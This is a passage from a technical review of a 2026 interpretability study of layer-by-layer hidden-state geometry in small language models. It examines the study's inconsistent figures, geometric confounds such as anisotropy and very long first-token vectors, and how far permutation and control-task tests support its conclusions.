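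The prompts do not isolate difficulty, because the reasoning problems are also the longest prompts, judging by the published examples. Length cannot explain the whole ranking, since the single words in the category family have higher curvature (0.49 to 0.54 radians) than the lexical variations, which run to four words. Difficulty doesn't explain that gap either, because reading "eagle" is no more demanding than reading "a small cat", and the prompt "cat" appears in both families, where it must have the same curvature.

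Some of the reported values also conflict. The researchers give a range of 0.54 to 0.61 radians for analogies in their main text, but 0.58 to 0.65 in their detailed results. In the abstract, they give 0.71 to 0.83 for reasoning and analogies together, but only the reasoning values fall in that range.

The effect sizes are harder to explain. Pandey and colleagues use Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the typical spread within the groups, and compute it on ranks. Computed this way, two groups of 30 that do not overlap have a d of about 3.4. In GPT-2, the curvature of reasoning problems has a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.31 and 0.05 for lexical variations. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, these groups hardly overlap, so d should be close to 3.4, or about 5.5 without the conversion to ranks. The reported value of 2.31 understates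 the effect, but it suggests that the means, spreads and effect sizes did not all come from the procedure described.

Seven months earlier, Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) used the same formula in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* and found much larger angles. They followed one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences through the 12 layers of BERT, and 1,055 of the 1,100 turns were between 80° and 100°. Random steps in a space with hundreds of dimensions also turn by about 90°. In all twelve models they tested, most turns were between 80° and 100°, but more fell outside that range than in random paths with the same step lengths.

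Unlike GPT-2, all of these models read text in both directions, which may account for some of the difference. Averaging over tokens is a less likely explanation, since even the single-word prompts in the 2026 study turn by only about 30°. Running the formula on individual tokens in GPT-2 would be a simple way to check. The earlier work also weakens, at least for length and curvature, the claim by Pandey and colleagues that nobody had applied such measures systematically with rigorous statistical controls.

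### The two senses of an ambiguous word

For this test the researchers wrote 15 pairs of sentences, such as "I walked along the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank", and measured the distance between the two vectors at each layer. In GPT-2, the distance rises from 0.11 at the embeddings to 0.67 at the last layer. They report that it grows 5.6-fold in GPT-2, 4.9-fold in TinyLlama and 5.1-fold in Qwen2.5, and that the separation starts at 21% to 23% of the depth. For matched pairs without an ambiguous word, the distance grows only 1.1-fold. Pandey and colleagues interpret the separation as gradual commitment to one sense of the word.

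This finding has the most serious problems. In the caption to the figure illustrating it, the researchers give distances of 0.103 and 0.666 and describe the 6.5-fold increase as "in mock data". Mock data are made-up numbers that researchers often use to test plotting code before they have real results. The caption may be left over from a draft, but its distances are almost the same as those in the main text, so a reader can't tell which values, if any, come from GPT-2.

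The main text also contains discrepancies. Dividing 0.67 by 0.11 gives 6.1, not 5.6. The researchers write that the distance in GPT-2 grows from about layer 5, which is 42% of the depth, not 22%. They cite a rank correlation of 0.81 "across models" as support for a consistent starting depth. Three models with different starting depths can only give a rank correlation of 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the figure must describe something else, perhaps the starting depths of individual word pairs. It is also unclear which prompts make up the comparison pairs. Fifteen pairs would need 30 more prompts, but the five families already account for all 150, and the researchers publish no examples.

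TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 add position information inside their attention blocks rather than to their embeddings, so the word "bank" has the same vector at the embedding layer in both sentences. The starting distance would be zero, and no ratio could be computed. The ratios of 4.9 and 5.1 therefore presumably come from averages over whole sentences. But the two sentences share only three of their six words, so their averages differ from the start, and the difference could grow for reasons unrelated to the ambiguous word.

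Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the ambiguous word's own vectors across 167 pairs of sentences in GPT-2 Small. The average cosine distance between the two senses was 0.069 in the early layers, 0.215 in the middle and 0.167 in the late layers. Separation therefore peaked in the middle layers and then fell slightly, whereas Pandey and colleagues report a steady rise to the end. Scott and colleagues chose their layer groups after seeing early results, which may sharpen the contrast.

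The sentences and the pooling are more likely causes of the disagreement than the type of distance, which can't explain it because straight-line distance and cosine distance rise and fall together for vectors of length 1. Scott and colleagues also found a peak in the middle layers for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, and they cite an earlier study by Ma and colleagues in which separation in the Llama and Qwen families rose and then fell in the late layers. The models' next-token predictions for the two senses kept diverging in those layers, so the smaller distance does not mean the distinction was lost.

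Di Sipio and colleagues made a more tightly matched comparison in BERT. They took sentences such as "They went to the river bank yesterday" and removed either "river" or, as a control, "yesterday". Removing "river" changed the path of "bank" more. Nearly all the other words stay the same, but the comparison still doesn't completely isolate meaning, because "river" is also right next to "bank".

### Three phases with fixed boundaries

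Pandey and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between a prompt's vectors at neighbouring layers, which is low when a layer changes the vector's direction a lot. In GPT-2, it is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. They call these phases encoding, elaboration and output preparation. In untrained networks, the similarity stays above 0.92 throughout.

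The study divides each model's layers into three phases, with boundaries defined at one quarter and three quarters of the depth. It reports as a finding that the boundaries fall at the same relative depths in all three models, but under this definition they would match in any set of models. The data can show only that similarity differs between these stretches of layers. To test whether the models share boundaries, the researchers would have to estimate the break points separately from each model's curve and compare them. The study's summary of results also lists three "phase transitions" per model, though three phases have only two boundaries.

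The phases do not fit well with the curvature results either. Curvature peaks between roughly 20% and 45% of the depth. In Pandey and colleagues' figures, similarity is higher after the first quarter than before it, although they write in their discussion that it drops sharply where curvature peaks. They connect this zone with earlier work on induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) and on knowledge retrieval in feed-forward blocks. They base the connection on matching layer ranges and measured neither process in these models.

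### Missing control results

Pandey and colleagues write in the abstract that all four effects vanish when the layers are shuffled and when the network is untrained. They report results for only four of the eight combinations of effect and condition.

| Finding | Untrained network | Shuffled layers |
|---|---|---|
| Categories draw together | no result | the rise disappears |
| Curvature depends on task | differences below 0.05 radians | no result |
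| Ambiguous words separate | no result | the steady increase disappears |
| Three phases | similarity above 0.92 throughout | no result |

The most important gap is the missing convergence index for the untrained networks. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the grouping comes from training and how much from the input tokens and the architecture. The shuffled-layer results cannot separate these causes, because shuffling destroys any trend with depth, whatever caused it.

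Pandey and colleagues promise full reproducibility details in an appendix, but the appendix lacks them and gives only a few example prompts from each family. They say the code, prompts and raw outputs are in a public repository. Rerunning the code would resolve most of these discrepancies with little effort.

### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Pandey and colleagues say that three decoder-only models of at most 1.5 billion parameters are too few to support strong claims about language models in general. They describe their prompts as linguistically narrow and call for separate tests on other languages, long texts and specialised subjects. They add that averaging over tokens hides what happens at individual positions, and that their measures depend on straight-line distance and on the coordinates of the vectors.

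The paper's most emphasized limitation is that all its findings are observational. According to the paper, testing whether the shape of a path affects the model's output would require experiments such as activation patching, in which researchers replace a hidden state with one from another prompt and record how the output changes.

The study nevertheless suggests that attempts to change how a model interprets an ambiguous word may work better before the word's two senses separate than afterwards. For GPT-2, that could mean before layer 3 or before layer 5, depending on which of the study's two starting points for the separation is correct.

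## Can the geometry of the vectors create or hide a rise with depth?

The geometry of the vectors can create or hide a rise with depth because distances between hidden states also depend on properties that are unrelated to any category and vary from layer to layer. The vectors at a layer may all point in a similar direction, and they usually get longer with depth. A few dimensions may account for most of the distance between prompts, and the first token's vector may be long enough to outweigh the rest when a prompt's token vectors are pooled.

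### A shared direction shrinks every distance

Suppose each prompt's vector is the sum of a shared part, identical for all prompts, and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. The individual parts of two prompts have a cosine of 0.5 if the prompts belong to the same category and 0 if they don't, which puts them 1 or 1.41 apart. Adding the shared part leaves these distances unchanged. Scaling the whole vectors to length 1, as Pandey and colleagues do before they compute the convergence index, does not:

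| Length of the shared part | Distance within the category | Distance to outsiders | Convergence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.632 | 0.185 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.414 | 0.414 |

If the shared part shrank with depth, the index would rise tenfold even though the individual parts kept the same arrangement. A growing shared part could hide a real tightening within a category. The ratio of the two distances is 1.41 in every row, so checking it would reveal both errors.

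Researchers usually measure anisotropy as the average cosine between random pairs of vectors. Ethayarajh drew attention to it in 2019 by measuring it in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and it is strong in recent models. For *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann sampled 5,000 random pairs per layer in 21 models of up to 14 billion parameters. At the layers where the models mixed languages most, the average cosine ranged from 0.86 in BLOOM-560M to 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. For program code, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports averages of at least 0.84 at every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder and at least 0.74 at every layer of CodeLlama.

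In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token pieces and tracked the vector of each piece's last token through the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium. The vectors clustered tightly around a common path, although the pieces had different meanings and endings. The cluster also stretched after every layer, so raw distances between unrelated texts grew with depth.

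Some measurements are lower. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last tokens of different prompts and found average cosines of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change over depth. The average cosine depends heavily on the model, and probably on the choice of token too.

### How large can the index get?

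Two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ are $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$ apart, because their squared distance expands to $1 + 1 - 2\cos\theta$. A cosine of 0.90 gives a distance of 0.447, and a cosine of 0.99 gives 0.141. Since the distance within a group can't be negative, the convergence index can't exceed the distance between the group and its outsiders.

If every member-outsider pair had the same cosine, an index of 0.41 would require that cosine to be at most $1 - 0.41^2/2$, or about 0.92. Real pairs differ, but the same limit applies to their average cosine, because the square root curves downwards and so the average distance is never larger than the distance computed from the average cosine.

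The limit of 0.92 applies when all members of a group have identical vectors, and any spread among them lowers it. The last column below is for groups whose members are half as far from each other as from outsiders.

| Model | Reported peak | Highest average cosine with outsiders, identical members | The same, with spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| TinyLlama | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
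| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

The peak for Qwen2.5-1.5B is hard to reconcile with the measured cosines. At a cosine of 0.84, the lowest value for Qwen2.5-Coder, outsiders would be 0.57 away. To reach the peak, members could then be only 0.04 apart, so ten animal words would need an average cosine of more than 0.999 with each other. At the 0.99 found in Qwen3-8B, the index could not exceed 0.14. Single English words may spread out more than program code or multilingual sentences do, but the difference would have to be large to explain the peak.

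TinyLlama's peak is easier to accept. If its vectors have an average cosine of 0.2, like the last-token vectors of the Llama model, outsiders could be about 1.26 away. The closest measurement to one on short pooled prompts comes from Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. *Lost in State Space* (2026) ran ten unrelated short sentences through it and found an average cosine of 0.453 between the pooled vectors, which would also allow distances large enough for TinyLlama's peak. The result depended heavily on the choice of vectors, since the model's raw internal state gave 0.9999.

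### Length and the final normalisation

Ferrando and colleagues describe evidence from several models that the length of hidden states grows exponentially with depth. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), this growth makes almost no difference to what each block computes, because the block normalises its input first. At an assumed growth rate of 5% per layer, vectors would be nearly four times as long after 28 layers, and the raw distances between them would grow too.

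Scaling every pooled vector to length 1 removes this growth from the convergence index. But Pandey and colleagues scale only after averaging the token vectors, so tokens with longer vectors still have more influence on the direction of the average.

The last point on a depth curve has a further problem, because the model normalises each token's vector once more after the last layer, before computing its predictions. The Hugging Face versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen2 return the last hidden state after this step, but all earlier ones without it. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) found that average vector length, excluding first tokens, rose gradually, jumped in the last block and dropped after the final normalisation. They saw this in LLaMA-7B and in a GPT-2 model, which they call GPT-2 Large, although the twelve blocks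 they describe match GPT-2 Small.

This step changes each vector's direction as well as its length, because it multiplies each dimension by its own learned weight. It also makes the token vectors more similar in length before pooling, which changes how much each contributes to the average. Sarfati and colleagues left this step out of their paths for GPT-2.

The final normalisation can't have produced the category peaks, which all come at least two layers before the end. It may have affected the result for ambiguous words, where the distances reported for GPT-2 correspond to a fall in cosine similarity from 0.994 at the embeddings to 0.78 at the last layer. Measuring the last layer before its normalisation would show how much of that fall the normalisation causes.

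### A few dimensions can dominate

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel called the few dimensions that dominate similarity scores and obscure the rest "rogue dimensions". Conjecture's *basic facts about language model internals* shows that the outlier dimensions in GPT-2 Small stay the same across layers and texts. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found the same consistency in GPT-2 Medium. The outliers there appear at every token position and are most extreme at the first.

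Sun and colleagues (2024) began a related line of work on "massive activations", which they define as values that exceed 100 and are at least 1,000 times the median size of the values in the same vector. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 24 models. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails it because its largest value, 7,968, is well above 100 but only about 574 times the median of its vector, 13.9. In the Qwen2.5 family, the largest values rise sharply in the early or middle layers and then stay high.

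If a dimension has nearly the same large value for every prompt, it makes all the vectors point in similar directions, which shrinks the distances between them once they are scaled to unit length. If the value varies for reasons unrelated to the category, it adds noise instead. Holmström and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and BLOOM-7.1B, where two directions held 98% of the variance at the layer with the highest value of their language-mixing measure.

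They then trained probes to identify the language of a text. At the affected layers, the probes did no better than chance on the high-variance directions but reached 96–99% accuracy on the remaining ones. Such a grouping would have little effect on a distance computed from the full vectors. Even if a category halved the variance in all the remaining directions, the average squared distance would fall by only 1%.

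High average cosines and concentrated variance don't always occur together. OPT-6.7B also had an average cosine of 0.99, but reaching 98% of the variance took 3,477 directions. Correcting one property may therefore leave the other in place.

### One very long vector at the start

In GPT-2 Small, the first token's vector is generally more than ten times as long as those at other positions, except in the early layers and the last one, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The LessWrong forum post *the curious case of the bos token* traces most of this to a value of about 3,000 in dimension 447, which the third layer's feed-forward block produces. Later positions typically have values about a hundred times smaller in that dimension.

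Llama-type models have the same feature. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that the first vector in Llama-3.2-3B has a length of 1.13 at the embeddings and about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20. The later length is about 14 times what is typical at other positions. It was identical in all eight prompts tested, because the first token is always the start marker and attention runs only backwards, so later tokens cannot affect it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) locates the jump in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 4.

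Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved how strongly such a vector shapes a layer. Let $c$ be the squared length of the first vector divided by the summed squared lengths of all the others. Then a single direction holds at least

$$p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

of the total squared length, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the other vectors line up with the first. For ten tokens and a first vector 14 times as long as the rest, $c$ is 196/9, and $p$ is about 96% even if $\alpha$ is zero. They also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the start marker. The marker's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the collapse towards one direction did not occur.

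This is a problem for single-word prompts, because when GPT-2 receives only "cat", that token is the first token. Ning and colleagues fed every token in the vocabulary to each model on its own, and the average vector length was again very high in the middle layers, so the long vector isn't limited to a special marker.

If at least nine tenths of such a vector's length comes from the shared part, and the word-specific part is no longer than an ordinary token's vector, two unrelated words would be about 0.14 apart after scaling. Even words with exactly opposite word-specific parts would be only about 0.2 apart, so an index of 0.41 among one-token words at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small would be impossible. This limit might not apply to words that the tokeniser splits if the researchers kept only the last piece.

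Qwen2.5-1.5B has a similar problem because its tokeniser adds no start marker by default. If the other 1,535 dimensions of the peak vector have roughly bell-shaped values with a median magnitude of 13.9, their combined length would be about 800, a tenth of the peak value. Two vectors with the same peak and otherwise unrelated values would then have a cosine of about 0.99. This estimate applies to single words if the peak falls on the first token. It may apply more widely, since *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports very large values in every token of Qwen2.5 models.

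In TinyLlama, the start marker would take the first position, so "cat" would have an ordinary vector. The researchers could therefore have found the reported peak if they used the last token's vector. If they averaged the token vectors and included the marker, they should have found hardly any distance between the words.

So far, the long first vector has only hidden differences, but it can also create a rise if the index compares words with whole sentences. For example, suppose a one-token prompt and a ten-token prompt have the same first vector. The nine later vectors are each a tenth as long, at right angles to the first, and have cosines of 0.5 with each other. After pooling and scaling, the two prompts are 0.58 apart, while two one-token prompts are 0 apart if their small individual parts are ignored. The index is therefore 0.58, even though the calculation contains no categories.

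If the first vector were thirty times as long as the others, the index would be only 0.22. The other vectors lengthen with depth while the first stays about the same length, so this ratio falls and the index rises through the middle of the network. Pandey and colleagues interpret a similar curve as semantic convergence. Whether this effect explains any of their result depends on which prompts they counted as outsiders, which their description does not make clear.

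Prompt length affects similarity in practice. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* compared code with English text in Qwen2.5-Coder. At some layers, a programming language's similarity to English had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in absolute value with the average length of its code samples.

### What the corrections remove

Subtracting the layer's average vector removes a direction common to all prompts. This changes the distances between prompts only if it is done before the vectors are scaled to length 1, because subtracting the same vector from every prompt's vector leaves straight-line distances unchanged. The correction also depends on which prompts go into the average. With two compact groups of equal size, subtracting their joint average puts their centres on exactly opposite sides of zero. After scaling, the centres are 2 apart, the maximum distance,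 even if the original gap was tiny and came from a difference in wording.

Subtracting the average vector makes little difference to some measures. Holmström and colleagues score language mixing from each token's five nearest neighbours, and the subtraction changed their score by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtraction also doesn't remove the first-token problem when each prompt's token vectors are pooled and the prompts differ in length. The first token supplies one of the five vectors in a five-token prompt but one of fifteen in a fifteen-token prompt, so much of the difference between prompts remains.

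Standardising each dimension to the same spread, as the generalised discrimination value does, stops a few dimensions from dominating. But it gives a dimension that contains only noise as much weight as one that separates the categories. With 30 prompts, the estimate of each dimension's spread has a typical error of about 13%, even for normally distributed data.

Deleting the dominant dimensions is riskier. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens in the model's predictions, and Conjecture reports that setting them to zero has a large effect on GPT-2 Small's prediction error. Neither result shows that these dimensions help separate animals from vehicles. If one category's words are more common than the other's, deleting the dimensions might remove word frequency as a confound, but it would also remove information the model uses.

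Dropping the first token before pooling removes the very long vector, and Ning and colleagues often did this. But for a one-token prompt in GPT-2 or Qwen2.5, it leaves nothing to measure. A researcher could put the same marker or neutral phrase before every word and then drop its tokens. The words would no longer come first, but the added text would become part of the context and may influence how the model reads them.

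Later tokens can cause the same problem. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found tokens in the middle of the input whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the start marker's from layer 2 onwards. Rotating these vectors away from that direction removed their massive values, and rotating an ordinary token's vector towards it created new ones. Checking the length of every token's vector is therefore safer than assuming that only the first is unusual.

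Rank-based distances avoid part of the problem. In the example with the shared part, the pairs of prompts are in the same order in all three rows, so representational similarity analysis would give each row the same score. However, ranks discard the size of the gap, and they don't help if a dominant dimension or the prompt length changes the order.

The least destructive option is to keep the original measure and report the quantities used to calculate it, starting with the two average distances. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the average cosine of random pairs and the number of directions that account for most of the variance. For the three small models, the average cosine alone would show whether indices of 0.41 to 0.58 were possible.

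## What do shuffled labels and shuffled layers rule out?

Shuffling the labels tests whether a grouping could be a coincidence, but not whether the groups differ in meaning, because groups that differ only in word length can also pass. Shuffling the layers tests much less, since it mostly puts the same measurements in a different order.

### A permutation test on 30 prompts

The ten animals, ten vehicles and ten emotions in the 2026 study form 435 pairs, 135 within a category and 300 between categories. At any one layer, the average between-category distance minus the average within-category distance gives a single number. It equals the convergence index averaged over the three categories, provided that only these 30 prompts count. A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce it:

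1. Leave all 30 vectors as they are.
2. Deal out the 30 labels again at random, ten of each kind.
3. Recompute the index with the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often a shuffled index is at least as high as the real one.

If $r$ of $R$ shuffles reach the real value, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{r + 1}{R + 1}$$

This is the formula that Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, use to test whether image models group written words by category. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real labelling as one of the possible ones, so $p$ is never zero. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/10,000. Trying every labelling is impractical, because the number of ways to divide 30 prompts into three groups of ten is

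$$\frac{30!}{(10!)^3 \times 3!} \approx 9.25 \times 10^{11}$$

In a random shuffle, every pair of prompts has the same chance of ending up within a group. The shuffled index is therefore zero on average for any set of vectors, even random numbers. An untrained network would show the same fall to about zero, so the average of the shuffled values is not evidence of learning, although Pandey and colleagues take the fall as confirmation that the convergence reflects learned semantic structure.

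The spread of the shuffled values shows how easily a real index could arise by chance. In an idealised case where all within-category distances are equal and so are all between-category distances, the shuffled values have a standard deviation of about 5% of the real index, or 0.02 for GPT-2's peak of 0.41. That peak would be about 20 standard deviations from zero, and no other division of the prompts would match it. If the reported indices are right, they are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

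Pandey and colleagues report shuffled peaks of 0.02 to 0.03, about the size a single shuffle would give. They fixed the random seed at 42 but don't give the number of shuffles. A permutation test with one shuffle can't produce a p-value below 1/2, and a value below 0.001 requires at least 1,000 shuffles. Their p < 0.001 may instead come from the Mann–Whitney test, which they use for all their comparisons.

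### Thirty prompts are not 435 measurements

The Mann–Whitney test on pairs compares the ranks of the 135 within-category distances with those of the 300 between-category distances. Its p-value is correct only if all 435 distances are independent. They aren't, because they come from 30 vectors, one per prompt, and moving one vector changes 29 distances.

A simple example shows the size of the error. Suppose the 30 prompts fall into two clumps of 15 for a reason unrelated to the categories. Two prompts are 1 apart if they share a clump and 2 apart if they don't. Assigning the category labels at random could put nine of the animals, three of the vehicles and three of the emotions in one clump. A Mann–Whitney test on the 435 distances would then give a p-value of about 0.0001.

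Of all random labellings, 1.4% match the clumps at least this well, so the correct p-value is 0.014. The Mann–Whitney test overstates the evidence by a factor of more than 100. A permutation test gives the correct value because each shuffle reassigns a prompt's label in all 29 of its pairs at once, which preserves the dependence between distances.

Replacing the pairs with one average distance per prompt reduces the sample to 30, but the averages still aren't fully independent, since those for "cat" and "ferry" both include the distance between the two. Shuffling the labels of whole prompts works for both pairs and averages.

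### Correcting for the number of layers

GPT-2 Small has 13 sets of hidden states, counting the embeddings, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 29. If the test at each layer were independent and had a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 49% in GPT-2 and 77% in Qwen. The actual chances are lower because neighbouring layers have similar vectors, but they are well above 5%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of layers. For Qwen, reaching this stricter threshold requires at least 579 shuffles. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from $m$ layers, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is no higher than $0.05 \times k/m$, and accepts the layers with the $k$ smallest p-values. Under suitable assumptions about how the tests depend on each other, this keeps the expected share of false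 positives among the accepted layers to 5% or less. Pandey and colleagues apply this method across prompt families but mention no correction across layers.

To test a claim about the highest point of a curve, it is better to search for that point again in every shuffle. For each shuffle, the researcher uses the same shuffled labels at all layers and records the highest index across them, then compares the real peak with these maxima. Using the same labels at all layers also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers. If the shuffled index varies much more at some layers than at others, dividing the index at each layer by its standard deviation across shuffles keeps those layers from supplying most of the maxima.

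Picking the best-scoring layer can make random labels look informative. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes predicted whether answers to medical questions were correct. The score was the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but one model reached 0.622 at its best layer. The scores with real labels were still higher, at 0.710 to 0.770. If a study had reported a best-layer score of 0.60 and compared it with the 0.488 average, the result would have looked like a finding even though shuffled labels can score higher.

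Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, give a more extreme example. They trained probes on Pythia-70M to tell memorised passages from paraphrases and took the best accuracy over five depths. If a probe was wrong more often than right, they reversed its guesses before scoring it. With shuffled labels, 5% of runs scored above 92.9%, so an accuracy of 90% with the real labels would not have been significant.

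### Shuffling has to include the training of the probe

The convergence index has nothing to train, so recomputing it after a shuffle takes little work. A probe is trained on its labels, so a researcher has to retrain it after every shuffle. Shuffling the labels only when scoring a finished probe leaves out the variation that comes from training.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured how often this shortcut causes false alarms in simulations of a test for benchmark questions in a model's training data. A method that resampled the questions but kept the trained probe fixed raised a false alarm in up to 9% of cases, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted the probe. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) kept the probe's scores fixed while shuffling and chose the layer without separate data. It acknowledges both weaknesses and therefore makes no claims of statistical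 significance from that analysis.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested its probes more carefully. With 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, the probes could fit any labelling perfectly. The researchers reran the whole procedure, including the choice of how strongly to penalise large weights, 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. With 200 shuffles, $p$ can't fall below 1/201, so no result could be significant after a Bonferroni correction across more than ten layers.

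### A pass shows a difference of some kind

A permutation test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them between prompts would not change the distribution of the data. A low p-value is evidence that the groups differ in some way that affects the vectors. The difference could be in meaning, but it could equally be in word length, word frequency, spelling or sentence form, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and all of these at once.

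Some studies claim more than shuffled labels can show. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* concludes from this control that its probe detects correctness and not spurious structure. But if correct answers tended to be shorter, a probe that used only length would also drop to chance when the labels were shuffled. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) more accurately describes shuffling as a test of whether performance depends on the match between labels and hidden states, or could arise from the mix of labels and the fitting procedure alone. That study also uses a separate classifier that receives only the surface text.

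Cacioli's work on numbers shows that a very low p-value can be weak evidence about meaning. The layers in the main analysis of all six models passed at p < 0.001 after correction, but the number of digits also changes between 9 and 10. The extra separation was absent for temperatures, where English separates "hot" from "cold" but the number of digits stays the same. Cacioli attributes the effect to the format of the numbers.

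A second comparison can measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from ordinary differences between texts. Besides shuffling labels, Rupa and Andy trained probes to distinguish two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Accuracy with shuffled labels stayed near 50%, but the paraphrase probes reached about 70% in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral-7B. With shuffled labels alone, the researchers would have attributed those extra 20 to 30 percentage points to memorisation. The probes for memorised passages scored higher still, so ordinary differences did not account for all of their accuracy.

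### Restricting the shuffle

A researcher who suspects that the categories also differ in some other way, such as length, can shuffle labels only among prompts that match in that respect. Suppose the 30 words include ten short, ten medium and ten long ones, with three or four words from every category at each length. Shuffling within each length leaves about 74 billion possible labellings. Each has the same mix of lengths in every category as the real data, so length alone can no longer produce a low p-value.

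If instead all the animal words are short, all the vehicle words medium and all the emotion words long, no allowed swap changes the labels. Only one labelling is possible, so $p$ is 1, as it should be when the data can't be used to separate the effects of length and meaning.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions. Success rates varied with position, so a probe could score well just by recognising where a state came from. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The probes still scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on the same scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1.

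Related prompts need a different restriction on shuffling. In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), several test items came from the same scenario, so each of the 1,000 shuffles remapped the four labels once per scenario and applied that mapping to every item in that scenario. The same rule would suit prompts that include several wordings for each animal. "Cat" and "a small cat" have similar vectors, so shuffling their labels separately would count one piece of evidence twice.

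A restricted shuffle controls only for the property the researcher chose. Gjølbye and colleagues compared how different models arrange 1,561 written words and names, and shuffled only among words of equal length. Every comparison scored better than all 1,000 shuffles, including those with an untrained image network, which can't have learned any meanings. Words of equal length can still share letters, and the researchers acknowledge that their shuffle doesn't control for such similarities.

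### The Mantel test

The same idea applies to representational similarity analysis, which correlates a table of measured distances with a table of predicted ones. In a Mantel test, the researcher shuffles the names of the prompts in one table and recomputes the correlation. If "cat" and "ferry" swap, so do their entire rows and columns. Shuffling the 435 distances individually would be wrong for the same reason that using the Mann–Whitney test on pairs is wrong. With a category table and an ordinary correlation, the Mantel test is equivalent to the permutation test on 30 prompts.

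Cacioli ran 10,000 such shuffles at each layer. The numbers 4 to 20 form 136 pairs, but the test correctly treats them as 17 items. The test can show that a predicted table is related to the measured distances, but not that one table fits better than another. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the tables with and without the digit boundary both fitted closely, and either would easily pass this test. The evidence for the boundary is the difference between the two fits, which needs a separate test.

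### Control tasks and selectivity

A trained probe might also do well by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. They gave each distinct word one random tag, so if "cat" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, every "cat" in the training and test texts had that tag. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag.

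Selectivity, the real accuracy minus the control accuracy, is high when the probe does much better with real tags than memorising alone would allow.

In a control task, each word keeps the same arbitrary tag in the training and test text, so accuracy can be far above chance. The maximum accuracy depends on how many of the test words also occurred in training. Shuffling the labels of individual examples can instead make "cat" a verb in one sentence and an adjective in the next. Little can then carry over to new sentences, so accuracy should fall to chance.

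*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) challenged the argument behind Hewitt and Liang's method, which was that only the probe itself can learn a control task, since the tags are random. If that were right, accuracy should not depend on which hidden states the probe receives. Li and colleagues tested this by repeating the control task on GPT-2 Small with random weights. The table combines results from both studies, including results for two layers of ELMo, an older language model. The studies used different texts, so the figures are comparable only within each model.

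| Hidden states and probe | Real tags (%) | One random tag per word (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| GPT-2 Small, linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| GPT-2 Small with random weights, linear | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

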